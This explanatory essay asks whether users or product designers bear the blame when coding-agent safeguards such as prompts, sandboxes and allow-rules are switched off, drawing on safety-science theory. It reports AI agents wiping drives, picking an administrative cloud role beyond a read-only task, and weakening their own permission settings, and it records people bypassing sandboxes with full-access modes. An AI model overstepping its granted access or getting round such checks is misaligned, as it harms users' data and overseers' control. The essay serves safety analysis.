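# User error or design fault when AI agent safeguards are switched off

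## Agent safeguards and the ways users turn them off

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write files and run commands until it completes a task the user has described in ordinary language. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Antigravity. Because a wrong command can delete files or take down a service, the makers ship these products with safeguards that can stop or limit an action before it does harm. Users can turn many of them off, and a large share do. When an agent then destroys something, people disagree about whether to blame the person who removed the safeguard or the product and working conditions that made removing it sensible.

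In late 2025, a Greek photographer, Tassos M, was using Antigravity to build a program that would sort his pictures into folders by rating. He ran it in Turbo mode, in which the agent executes commands without asking first. The agent wiped his entire D: drive, bypassing the Recycle Bin, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025). Judging from the agent's output afterwards, the command was meant to clear the project's cache but pointed at the root of the drive.

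Other Reddit users blamed Tassos for that choice. Experts have also blamed themselves. In 2025, Steve Yegge, a veteran software engineer, gave an agent access to his live cloud systems, and it wiped a database password and locked his network. In a passage reposted by the developer Simon Willison (2025), Yegge wrote that running agents with permission checks disabled is "dangerous and stupid". Tassos accepted part of the blame but held that the designer shared it, for building a system with "zero guardrails against obviously dangerous commands". He was not a developer, and Google advertised Antigravity to hobbyists as well as professionals.

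### How a coding agent acts

The language model in an agent produces text, some of it in the form of commands, but cannot open or change files itself. A second program, installed on the user's machine, picks out each command, runs it and sends the result back to the model, which then proposes the next one. This loop repeats many times during a long task.

*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent runs such commands on the user's own machine. Bolin writes that this is among the most frequent things Codex does and that it carries risk. Unless something restricts it, a command runs under the user's account, and the operating system lets it do whatever the user could do, such as empty a folder, read a stored password, or log in to a company server. A mistyped path in a command from the model therefore does as much damage as the same path typed by hand.

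### The layers of protection

The most visible safeguard is the permission prompt, which shows the user one proposed action and waits for approval before the tool carries it out. Products differ considerably in how often they require approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally required it before every file write and every shell command (a line of text that instructs the operating system). Codex requires it less often. Under the usual defaults described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can freely edit files and run commands inside the project folder, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network.

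Codex can ask for approval less often because it runs commands in a sandbox, a set of limits the operating system enforces on which files and networks the agent can reach. Apple's Seatbelt provides these limits on a Mac, and bwrap and seccomp provide them on Linux. A sandboxed command cannot write outside the project folder. OpenAI also keeps the folder that holds the project's version history read-only, so an agent in the sandbox cannot destroy the record a user would need to undo its edits.

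An approval prompt lets the user decide whether an action runs, while a sandbox limits what the action can reach once it does. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code makes the same distinction. A sandbox also greatly reduces the number of prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted someone. A sandbox confined to Tassos's project folder would have stopped a deletion at the root of his drive without needing his attention.

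Users can further reduce the number of prompts with an allow-rule, a standing instruction that lets a class of commands run without asking for approval. For example, a user who keeps approving the same code formatter can allow only that formatter. Claude Code also has deny rules, which block a class of commands in every mode. In Codex, an allow-rule can also let the matching commands run outside the sandbox.

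An automatic reviewer is a separate AI model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and OpenAI calls its version Auto-review. OpenAI's reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise have gone to the user, such as a request to leave the sandbox. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's reviewer covers shell commands and web requests more generally but skips edits inside the project folder, which a user can inspect and reverse later.

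These controls all operate around the agent itself, but much of what an agent can damage is elsewhere, in databases and cloud services that accept commands from anyone with the right credentials. The agent's access role, which is the set of rights attached to the account it uses, limits what it can do there. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes attempts to run migrations (changes to a database's structure or contents) against a production database, the live one a service depends on. Such an attempt fails if the agent has a read-only role, however badly it has misunderstood its task.

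Companies often require a second person to approve a change before it enters the shared code or reaches live systems. This constrains an agent only if the agent's credentials don't let it bypass the approval. Anthropic's reviewer therefore blocks agents by default from pushing changes directly to the main copy of the code or starting a production deployment.

The last safeguard is a backup, which doesn't prevent a loss but can make it reversible. Tassos had copies of most of his files on another drive. A Codex user who lost about 240 gigabytes reported in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, that four recovery programs had failed. Version control, which programmers use to store successive states of their code, can also reverse some losses. Codex checks for it on launch and recommends read-only mode in folders that lack it.

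The operator is whoever runs the agent and can change its settings. This is usually the user, but an employer may set the policy instead. For example, administrators can fix Claude Code's starting mode for a whole organisation. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) distinguish permissions that a product applies to all its users from permissions that vary by user. They surveyed 21 proposed systems of user-level permissions, compared them with five commercial agents, and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

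### What "disabled" can mean

People use the phrase "the safeguards were disabled" for at least five situations, which differ in how much the operator knowingly chose.

The simplest way to turn off safeguards is a bypass mode, which removes permission prompts and, in some tools, the sandbox too. Product names for it include full access, Turbo and YOLO mode. In Codex, the `--yolo` flag removes both the prompts and the sandbox, but a user can also turn off only the prompts. Claude Code's bypass mode is narrower. It leaves the sandbox as a separate setting, and deny rules still apply. No allow rule can approve deleting what Anthropic calls a critical path, such as the home folder, and an attempt to delete one triggers a prompt even in bypass mode, unless the user has turned off that check too.

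Users normally have to turn on a bypass mode deliberately. Claude Code ignores the setting in a project's own settings files, so users cannot pick it up from there by accident. Users who turn on such a mode are not necessarily reckless. In its documentation, OpenAI directs users to full access when they run Codex inside a suitably configured container, a walled-off software environment that provides the isolation in place of the sandbox. The user who lost 240 gigabytes had no such container and had turned on full access because the sandboxed agent could not create files without running Python scripts. Another participant in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, who lost 700 gigabytes after giving Codex full access, called the loss "partially my fault" and also asked OpenAI to add safeguards on deletion.

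A broad allow-rule can have the same effect. If a user allows every command that begins with `python`, the agent can write code that deletes a folder or uploads a file and run it without a prompt, because Python executes whatever code it receives. The user may have wanted only to stop answering the same question about a test script. Trębacz and colleagues found one configuration file inside OpenAI that always allowed the command `codex exec --yolo`, which let the agent start a second copy of itself without prompts or a sandbox.

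A user who lets an agent run any command may still be protected by other safeguards. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) includes a Claude Code settings file that allows every shell command but keeps the sandbox on and denies access to the web and to the folders where login keys are usually stored. Denying the download program `curl` by name would not stop a Python script from opening the same connection, so much of the protection depends on how the sandbox limits the network.

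In the third situation, the user changes no settings but approves prompts without reading them. Anthropic calls the cause approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from approving many harmless requests. A settings file would not show that a user has stopped reading the prompts, and a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of it, because most requests are harmless and should be approved.

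Sometimes the prompts and the sandbox work as designed, but the agent holds credentials that allow more than the task requires. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The automatic reviewer caught the mismatch. Otherwise, the person would have had an over-powerful role in use without having changed any setting marked dangerous.

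Finally, the protection may never have been on. As of May 2026, Codex sent approval requests to the user unless someone edited the configuration to send them to the automatic reviewer. After a group of file deletions that July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, said the deletions were most common in full access mode, without the sandbox and "without auto review being enabled", in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. The statement lists these conditions together, but users who enabled full access had removed a protection, while those who never enabled Auto-review had only kept the default setting.

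An agent can also weaken a safeguard itself, for example by editing its own permission settings. This is a different problem because no operator chose it. Some losses may also occur when no safeguard was disabled. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a contributor reported that the contents of a friend's Documents folder on a Mac disappeared in September 2026, on the friend's first day of using Codex, with prompts on and the sandbox limited to a single subfolder. The report is unconfirmed, but it is a reason to check the session log before assuming that a safeguard was disabled.

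### How common bypassing is

The best public figures come from Anthropic's August 2026 announcement that auto mode would become the default for most Claude Code plans. OpenAI's April account of Auto-review adds an observation about the company's own staff.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 25% | Interactive Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode |
| 62% | Claude Code users who have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command |
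| 49.5% | Active command-line users of Claude Code who have written a shell allow-rule by hand, as of June 2026 |
| 5% | Active command-line users whose rule allows any shell command |
| 43% | Further active command-line users with a rule for an interpreter such as Python or Node |
| "Sizable minority" | Internal OpenAI users of Codex who allow every command beginning with `python` |

The first figure is a share of sessions. Someone who opens ten sessions a day counts ten times as much as someone who opens one, so the share of users who work this way could differ from a quarter. The figure also excludes automated runs and any later change of mode. Anthropic advises users to run bypass mode only in isolated environments, but it does not say how many of these sessions ran in one, which makes a large difference to how alarming the figure is.

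The 62% figure is the least precise of the set because it counts both people who work in bypass mode every day and people who once clicked "don't ask again" on a single harmless command. It shows little more than that most users have waived a prompt at some point.

The allow-rule figures are more informative. If the 5% and the 43% are both shares of all active command-line users, as seems natural, then about 48 of the 49.5 percentage points are users with rules broad enough to let the agent run nearly anything, and almost no one has only narrow rules, the kind the feature seems made for. Anthropic describes the interpreter rules as "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing every command, and reports that the share of users with a handwritten rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. An unknown number of these users also use bypass mode, so these percentages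 can't be added to the share who use it.

OpenAI gives no number for its "sizable minority", and its staff are not typical customers. But because they work at the company that builds Codex, they are better placed than most to know what a rule for `python` permits. Some of them wrote one anyway, even though such a rule lets the command run outside the Codex sandbox. Ignorance of the risk therefore can't be the whole explanation, and convenience and speed must account for some of it.

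Both companies published these findings while promoting an automatic reviewer as the remedy, so they had a reason to make manual approval look bad. I see no sign that the counts are wrong, but the companies chose what to count. The Anthropic figures also predate the August 14 change to Claude Code's default mode. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow-rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run and restores them when the user switches to another mode, so a similar share of users with broad rules would now mean less exposure.

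These figures help interpret rates of harm, though none of them is one. If a quarter of sessions run in bypass mode, about a quarter of accidents would occur in that mode even if it made no difference to safety. Sottiaux's finding that the July deletions were most common in full access mode would be more informative if his statement had included the share of all Codex sessions that run in that mode.

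## Why safety science distrusts "human error" as an explanation

The Reddit users who blamed Tassos M for running Antigravity in Turbo mode gave a kind of explanation that safety researchers have argued against since the 1940s. Safety science studies how accidents happen and how organisations prevent them, mostly in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and medicine. Many of its best-known researchers hold that "human error" can be an accurate description of what someone did and still explain too little to prevent the next accident. Their argument has six premises:

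1. The design of equipment leads skilled people into the same errors again and again. Paul Fitts and Richard Jones argued this from pilots' own accounts in the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947).
2. Behind most unsafe acts lie earlier decisions by designers and managers, as Reason (2000), in *Human error*, argued.
3. Pressure to save money and effort moves ordinary work towards the limits of safety. This is the thesis of Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*.
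4. People apply the label "human error" after the event, so it should open an inquiry. David Woods and colleagues made this case in *Behind Human Error* (1994), and Sidney Dekker made it in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002).
5. Accidents happen when the controls that should keep a system within safe limits fail, and the operator is only one of those controls. Nancy Leveson set this out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004).
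6. Anyone who traces causes backwards has to stop somewhere, and knowing the outcome makes it tempting to stop at the last person involved. Jens Rasmussen described the stopping problem in 1990. Baruch Fischhoff (1975) and Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) measured how outcomes distort judgement.

If these premises hold, stopping the explanation at the operator leaves in place whatever would lead the next operator to do the same. Support for the premises is uneven, because the cockpit research and the bias experiments collected data, while the rest of the work consists mostly of models that researchers built from accident reports and fieldwork.

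### Cockpit controls and "pilot error"

During the Second World War, pilots of the B-17, the B-25 and the P-47 often landed safely and then raised the wheels when they meant to raise the flaps, the movable surfaces on the wings. In 1943 Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist in the US Army, investigated why. According to *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997), he immediately noticed that the two controls were side by side and were either identical switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47 the controls were apart and worked differently, and copilots never made the error. The wartime fix was to attach a small rubber-tyred wheel to the end of the landing-gear control and a wedge to the end of the flap control. Pilots of the modified planes stopped raising their wheels after landing.

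The comparison with the C-47 makes the story persuasive, because careless pilots should have made the same error in every aircraft. But Roscoe wrote largely from memory and correspondence, and gives no accident counts from before and after the change. Walsh (2022), in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, is slightly more cautious and describes the confusion as virtually gone, but also gives no figures.

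Fitts and Jones later collected such errors systematically. Walsh summarises their study of 460 errors in operating aircraft controls, which included using the wrong control, forgetting one and being unable to reach one. Fitts and Jones observed that engineers had usually been responsible for mechanical failures, and the people in charge of selection, training and operations for pilot errors. This gave engineers, who could have changed the controls, little reason to study why pilots misused them.

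Their companion report for the Aero Medical Laboratory covers 270 errors in reading instruments. They asked pilots to describe an error they had made or watched someone else make, and accepted only detailed first-hand accounts, which they kept anonymous. The most common specific error was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet, which 36 pilots described. The standard altimeter showed height with three pointers on one dial, so it was easy to read the hundreds correctly and get the thousands wrong. One pilot described a copilot who kept descending on a dark night because of this misreading. The pilot conceded that it "might seem extremely stupid" but said he had seen it happen before.

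First pilots made 125 of the 270 errors and cadets made 48, so experience did not make pilots immune. It may still have helped, but the report gives no flying hours for each group, so their error rates can't be compared. Fitts and Jones also began by assuming that many pilot errors were due to design, so their interviews illustrate that view better than they test it. A redesign like the one Chapanis prompted is a better test because only the cockpit changes.

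Differences between products can lead users into the same kind of error. TIME's *Right Pew, Wrong Church* describes a copilot in a Constellation who moved the lever that would have raised the flaps in a DC-4. In the Constellation, the lever in that position controlled the landing gear, and the aircraft dropped seven feet onto the runway. A safety lock that should have kept the wheels down had also failed. Bypass modes in coding agents can cause similar errors because some also remove the sandbox and others do not. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied the wartime categories to drivers and computer users and found that control errors in cars and computers were very similar.

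### Kinds of unsafe act, and what lies behind them

The wartime pilots knew which control they wanted but reached for the wrong one. Other accidents begin when someone makes a bad plan or breaks a rule. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, distinguished these kinds of error in his book *Human Error* (1990). The examples below apply his categories to a coding agent.

| Unsafe act | What goes wrong | Example |
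|---|---|---|
| Slip | Attention fails while the person carries out a sound plan | A user means to reject a command and clicks "approve" |
| Lapse | Memory fails | A user turns on bypass mode for one task and forgets to turn it off |
| Mistake | The action goes as planned, but the plan is wrong | A user wrongly believes the agent cannot reach files outside the project |
| Violation | The person deliberately departs from a rule, usually without wishing harm | An employee uses bypass mode against company policy |

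Errors and violations need different remedies. A clearer button may prevent a slip but will do little about a violation. In *Understanding adverse events* (1995), Reason held that errors come mainly from problems with information, and violations from motivation and the social setting, such as a supervisor who breaks the rule too.

In his 2000 article, Reason contrasted two ways an organisation can respond to error. Under the person approach, managers look for carelessness or weak motivation and respond with posters, extra procedures, retraining and discipline. Under the system approach, they expect people to err and ask why the defences failed. He conceded that blaming an individual is emotionally satisfying and legally convenient, and that people do appear free to choose between safe and unsafe behaviour. But the person approach separates the act from the circumstances that provoked it,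 and those circumstances can then provoke the same error in someone else. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000) makes the same point about hospitals, where blaming someone leaves the other factors behind the error unchanged.

Reason used the term "latent conditions" for weaknesses that exist before an accident. They arise from decisions by designers, builders, managers and procedure writers. Some, such as time pressure or understaffing, make errors more likely. Others weaken the defences directly, such as an alarm so unreliable that staff ignore it. He contrasted them with active failures, the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system, which usually have immediate and short-lived effects. In his Swiss cheese model, each defence is a slice with holes, and a hazard causes harm only when the holes in many slices momentarily line up.

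A disabled safeguard on a coding agent can resemble both an active failure and a latent condition. Reason's example of an active failure was the Chernobyl operators switching off successive safety systems, which triggered the explosion. A broad allow-rule, by contrast, may sit in a configuration file for months before the agent proposes a destructive command. The operator created the weakness, but by the time of the accident it works like a latent condition, and the operator may have forgotten it.

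### How ordinary work drifts towards the boundary

The idea of latent conditions does not explain why defences wear away in organisations that want to be safe. Jens Rasmussen, who worked on industrial risk for decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, proposed a mechanism in his 1997 article.

Rasmussen pictured work as movement inside a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Workers have considerable freedom in how they do a job, and they constantly try small variations, which he compared to the random movement of gas molecules. Managers push them away from economic failure, and they move away from excessive effort on their own. Both pressures move them towards the safety boundary. A safety campaign pushes them back, but only while it continues.

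People may not notice the drift because well-designed systems have several layers of defence, so skipping one usually has no visible effect. Whether skipping it is safe depends on what other people have done to the remaining layers. A programmer who turns off permission prompts may be relying on restricted credentials without knowing that a colleague has given the agent's account administrative rights.

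Rasmussen illustrated this with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. His diagram of the accident includes extra equipment weight, overloaded lorries, excess passengers, the ship's transfer to a route with a different berth, and time pressure on the crew. Separate departments and companies made these decisions, each trying to save money in its own area, and none could see the combined effect.

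He also argued that people practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can hold a strike by "working-according-to-rules". Even nuclear operators modify their instructions, often rationally given their workload and time. After an accident, an investigator can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule by following normal practice. Rasmussen thought this helps explain why reviews so often call human error a determining factor, in 70 to 80% of cases by his account. That percentage is weak evidence that people are the main hazard unless we also know how often they break the same rules when nothing goes wrong. The same caution applies to the share of agent accidents that happen in bypass mode.

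Rasmussen did not measure the pressures in his model. Much of his evidence came from organisations that had suffered disasters, so it doesn't show how many others drifted just as far without one, or moved back. The growth in handwritten allow-rules among Claude Code users is consistent with drift, but also with users discovering a convenient feature.

He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people learn to work near it. He doubted that a wider safety margin would last, because people tend to adapt until they have used it up.

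### Error as the start of an inquiry

Woods and colleagues argued that "human error" is a judgement people make once they know that something went wrong. The same improvisation may earn praise when it succeeds. *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, a chapter of Reason's book *The Human Contribution* (2008), describes how front-line staff keep imperfect systems running through timely adjustments. Successful adjustments attract little attention, so accident files contain mostly the failures.

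Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, described the disagreement as one between an old view and a new view. In the old view, systems are basically safe and unreliable people are the main threat to them. In the new view, error is a symptom of deeper trouble in the system, and people have to create safety while pursuing other goals. Investigators who follow him assume local rationality, meaning that what people did made sense to them given their goals, knowledge and pressures at the time. They reconstruct what the person saw and wanted at each step, and they avoid sentences that begin "he should have" because these describe something that did not happen.

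The Codex user who lost 240 gigabytes after turning on full access said he did it because the sandbox got in the way of creating files. That explains his choice and gives OpenAI something to investigate. Saying he should have kept the sandbox is good advice, but it doesn't explain why he turned it off. His account doesn't settle whether turning on full access was wise, since a reckless choice can also make sense to the person making it.

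Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. A system stays safe while certain constraints hold, such as a rule that an agent must not delete files outside its project folder. People, software, managers and regulators all act as controllers that enforce these constraints. Each needs a goal, a way to act, information about the current state, and an accurate model of the process it controls. Control can fail because a controller omits a necessary action, takes an unsafe one, acts at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late.

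For the Antigravity deletion, a Leveson-style analysis would start by identifying the safety constraint and who or what was supposed to enforce it. Turbo mode removed the user's approval. If no other control could keep a mistaken command from reaching the root of the drive, the explanation has to include both the user's decision to use Turbo mode and Google's decision not to provide a second control. Her model also raises doubts about the approval step itself. Rasmussen, who also regarded risk management as a control task, wrote that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." A user who can't tell what a command will do can stop it, but lacks the information to decide well whether to do so.

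### Where the search for causes stops

An accident has no natural first cause. In *Human error and the problem of causality in analysis of accidents* (1990), Rasmussen observed that analysts trace events backwards until they reach something familiar enough to count as an explanation, something they know how to fix, or a point where the evidence runs out. Someone allocating responsibility tends to stop at a person who was in control of their own actions, while an engineer trying to improve the system may continue past that point.

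In Tassos's case, the files disappeared because the agent issued a deletion command with the wrong target. The command ran because Turbo mode was on, and Turbo mode was available because Google had built it. Google had commercial reasons to offer an agent that works without interruption. An explanation can stop at any of these causes and still be true. Stopping at Turbo mode identifies a particular person's choice, which matters for judging responsibility, but it doesn't show that changing that person's behaviour is the best way to prevent another deletion.

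An investigator's theory of accidents also affects where they stop looking for causes. According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, the assumptions in a model directly shape the analysis and therefore its results. The domino model from the 1930s represents an accident as five falling dominoes, four of which mainly concern the person, so an investigator who uses it will probably find a person at fault.

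Knowing the outcome adds psychological pressure. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Fischhoff gave students a short passage about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. One group was not told what had happened, and four other groups were each told that a different outcome was the true one. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

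Students who had no outcome information gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those who read that the British had won gave it about 57%. Students who read a false report that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory about 38%, compared with 21% in the group without outcome information. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, or as other students who did not know it would. They still overestimated how predictable it had been.

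People who read about a wiped drive already know the outcome, like Fischhoff's informed students, so they will probably overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand. Evidence from before the accident, such as the warning the product displayed, the documentation, and the user's own messages, is a better guide to what the user could have foreseen. Some of it may count against the user. For example, Anthropic's advice on isolating bypass mode can be read as a warning without hindsight.

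Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988) reports five studies of a related problem, conducted with undergraduates. In one case, a doctor had to decide whether to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants read the same odds, then learned either that the operation had succeeded or that the patient had died. They rated the doctor's thinking as better when the patient lived. Participants in the studies let outcomes affect their ratings even though those who were asked thought outcomes should not count.

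Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable after it has happened, while outcome bias makes a decision seem better or worse depending on its result, even when the odds are fixed and known. Both make it easier to call an operator reckless after a loss. Yet if turning on bypass mode under particular conditions is reckless, it is equally reckless in the sessions that end well. Baron and Hershey told their participants the odds, so the patient's death added no information about the odds. But nobody has given users reliable odds that an agent will delete their files, so a deletion is some evidence of the risk, though much weaker evidence of what the user knew when choosing the setting.

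### Does the critique cover a deliberate choice?

Much of the best evidence against "pilot error" as an explanation comes from people who accidentally pulled the wrong lever or misread a dial. Someone who starts Codex with `--yolo` deliberately removes a protection, so applying the critique to them may go beyond its evidence. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* says Reason's model draws attention to randomness, "as opposed to deliberate action".

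Reason intended his account to cover deliberate acts. He wrote that the Chernobyl operators "wrongly violated plant procedures", then argued that virtually all such acts have a history that runs back in time and up through the organisation. How much that history explains depends on why the person broke the rule. In his 1995 article, Reason divided violations into routine, necessary and optimising ones.

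A routine violation is habitual corner-cutting, typically where an easier way is available and nobody objects. The OpenAI staff who allowed every command beginning with `python` may be an example. If many competent people at the same company take the same shortcut, the effort of following the rule and the lack of any objection explain it better than a defect in one person's character.

Necessary violations occur when breaking the rule seems the only way to get the job done. The Codex user whose sandboxed agent could not create files is a plausible case, although he could also have given up on the task or found a container. A fatal hospital accident described in *Individual and Collective Mindfulness* comes close to this category. The local protocol required staff to package two cancer drugs separately and give them on separate days. The patient, an 18-year-old who had largely recovered from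 leukaemia, often missed appointments, so someone put both drugs in one package to spare him a second visit. Two inexperienced doctors then injected his spine with a drug meant for a vein, and he died about three weeks later. The deliberate, well-meant decision to combine the drugs in one package had removed a barrier that would have protected him from the doctors' mistake.

An optimising violation serves a personal goal, such as excitement or relief from boredom. The critique of "human error" is less useful here. Someone who gives an agent unrestricted access to a company's live database because it is fun to watch is not working around an unworkable rule, and their motive is a large part of the explanation. The organisation can still ask why its credentials allowed this.

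So the critique extends to many deliberate choices, most convincingly to routine and necessary violations. Choosing to remove a safeguard is also different from choosing to cause the loss, as Tassos did not choose to wipe his drive when he chose Turbo mode.

Reason's categories are also hard to apply to AI agents because a violation requires a rule, and an individual using a setting that the product offers may not be breaking one. Anthropic's instruction to isolate bypass mode is closer to a manufacturer's warning than to a workplace procedure. An employee who gets round a company policy is more clearly committing a violation. Reason wanted organisations to distinguish blameless from blameworthy acts as part of a just culture, so he did not think a system explanation excused everyone.

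### Objections to systems explanations

Critics can complain that a systems explanation is impossible to refute. Every organisation has latent conditions such as imperfect tools, tired staff and conflicting goals, so an investigator who looks for them after an accident will find some. Reason called them "inevitable". If they are present everywhere, finding them in one accident doesn't show that they caused it. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) notes that researchers have widely criticised Reason's popular Swiss cheese model.

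The complaint is fair against many individual accident reports, but the general theory makes predictions that could fail. Reason held that the same circumstances provoke similar errors regardless of the people involved. It would count against him if a few careless users caused most losses with every agent they tried, and support him if losses depended on the product and its settings and fell after a redesign while the users stayed the same. Losses could be compared before and after Claude Code changed its default to auto mode in August 2026, though Anthropic's frequent model changes would make the result harder to interpret.

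Reason also came to worry that investigators look too far from the event. In his 1999 chapter *Are we casting the net too widely in our search for the factors contributing to errors and accidents?*, he argued that remote influences such as economic pressure affect many organisations that have no accident, and that managers usually can't do much about them. Investigators can therefore stop when they find something that distinguishes the accident from normal operation and that someone can change. Competition between AI companies may have contributed to Turbo mode, but the lack of a check on deletions at the root of a drive is closer to the event and much easier to fix.

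In *Individual and Collective Mindfulness* (2008), Reason called the system approach a vast improvement on treating people as hazards, but pointed out that nurses and junior doctors have little chance to change the system and still need ways to recognise a dangerous situation. He suggested that they rate their own condition, the surroundings and the task from one to three each, and be on guard if the total is six or more. A tired programmer about to let an agent work on a live database could use the same method. Reason hoped that the person and system models would eventually work together. He also warned that when capable staff constantly make local fixes, they can hide problems from the managers who should solve them.

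Finally, designers also work under pressure. If an operator's choice made sense under pressure, the engineer's choice to ship the product without another check presumably did too. Excusing the operator and condemning the engineer would only apply the person approach to someone else. Rasmussen's model supports this objection, since its managers, shipyards and regulators all respond to pressures of their own. Reason likewise wrote that the decisions behind latent conditions may be mistaken "but they need not be".

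The best reply accepts the symmetry and separates blame from prevention. A designer may be no more at fault than an operator and still be in a better position to prevent the next loss. A user who learns to avoid a dangerous setting is safer, but a check that the maker adds on deletions outside the project folder can protect everyone who uses the product, including people who have never read the warning.

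## What makes switching safeguards off attractive

In both routine and necessary violations, as Reason describes them, following the rule burdens a person every day, while the accident it would prevent almost never happens. Users of coding agents are in this position many times an hour, because each permission prompt takes a few seconds to read and nearly every command they are asked to approve is harmless. Broken sandboxes, overnight runs, output targets, colleagues' habits and vendors' advertising can all add to the temptation to switch safeguards off.

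### What reading a prompt costs and what it saves

For a single prompt, the decision comes down to a short calculation. Reading it pays only if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the command is dangerous, d is the chance that the reader catches the danger, L is the loss to the reader if the command runs, and c is the cost of reading.

In an invented example, reading a prompt takes six seconds, the programmer's time costs $100 an hour, and one command in 5,000 is dangerous. Reading each prompt then costs about $0.17 (c). If the programmer would catch half of the dangerous commands (d = 0.5), reading is worth the cost only when a dangerous command would cost more than about $1,700. At a measured catch rate of 13.6% (d = 0.136), the break-even loss is about $6,250. A programmer experimenting in a folder with copies elsewhere has much less than that to lose, while one whose agent can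 reach a customer database may have far more.

The answer depends heavily on p, which users can't observe. In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of Codex use, OpenAI's automatic reviewer denied 7 of the 720 requests it handled. If all seven had been dangerous, p would be about 1 in 100, and at d = 0.5 reading would be worthwhile for any loss above $35. A denial doesn't prove that a command would have done damage, so p is probably lower, though it's unclear by how much.

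The formula also treats all prompts alike. In practice, a user can skim routine requests and carefully read those that would delete files or affect a live system, where p and L are high. Bypass mode removes both kinds of prompt, so the user can no longer do this.

L is the loss to the person reading the prompt, so the calculation changes when an employer or customer bears most of the damage. Suppose a deletion costs $10,000 in total, and the employee running the agent bears a tenth of it through lost work and embarrassment. At a catch rate of d = 0.5, reading a prompt saves everyone affected a combined $1 on average, about six times the 17 cents of effort it takes. The employee's share of that saving is 10 cents, so reading is worth the effort to the employee only if the total loss exceeds $17,000, or $62,500 at the lower catch rate.

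The employer usually pays for the six seconds too, which can make employees more willing to read. Someone on an hourly wage who would lose their job over an outage has good reason to read everything. Reading is a burden to employees mainly when it cuts into something they care about or that their manager measures, such as a free evening or an output target.

### Interruptions and unattended runs

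At six seconds each, the 720 requests in the Codex snapshot would take 72 minutes to read. Waiting is often the larger burden. An agent that needs approval does nothing until the user notices, and the user then has to drop another task and work out what the agent was doing. According to Trębacz and colleagues, these restrictions frustrate users and often make long background sessions impossible, and users respond by switching to full access, writing broad allow-rules or approving commands they don't understand. This is plausible, but they give no count of users who switched for that reason. By their figures, Auto-review cuts stops for human approval roughly 200-fold.

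When David Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, the Windows version had no sandbox. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, he recalls that users could either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read a file, or turn on full access. Users who chose full access were avoiding an approval process much more tiresome than the one Mac users had.

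On a long run, an approval prompt can waste far more than six seconds. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes for the morning. Zhou told the story in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about customers (Vorwerck, 2026). If the agent had needed Zhou's approval at 10:05 p.m., it would have stood idle all night. If losing a night's work costs even $100, the break-even loss rises from $1,700 to $1 million, using the invented values above (d = 0.5). Almost nobody, however careful, would keep manual prompts on for such a run, so its safety has to come from something that works while the user is asleep.

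Zhou's story also shows that engineers under this pressure don't always bypass safeguards. Nuro's engineers hated approving prompts, but the company would not let them skip the prompts because the security and legal risks were too great. Before Anthropic released auto mode, Zhou was building a substitute in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and a person reviewed the sensitive ones. That took skill and time that a hobbyist like Tassos M would not have had. Vorwerck was writing to promote auto mode and interviewed satisfied customers, so the customers' accounts are better evidence of how some engineers reason than of how most behave.

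### When the sandbox stops the work

On 2 April 2026, the developer of roborev, a tool that has AI agents review code, turned off the sandbox for Codex reviews. The original record is pull request 616 (a proposed change to shared code), *fix: use --sandbox danger-full-access for Codex review mode* (wesm, 2026).

Until then, roborev had run these reviews in read-only mode, in which, according to OpenAI, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In roborev's automated jobs, the Linux sandbox program bwrap was blocking loopback networking, the connection a computer makes to itself, which made git commands fail. Codex needed git, a version-control program, to inspect large changes, so the reviews reported that the code was inaccessible. The less restrictive workspace-write mode had the same fault, for which wesm cited an existing report in OpenAI's bug tracker.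 That left full access, which Codex calls `danger-full-access`, as "the only working option".

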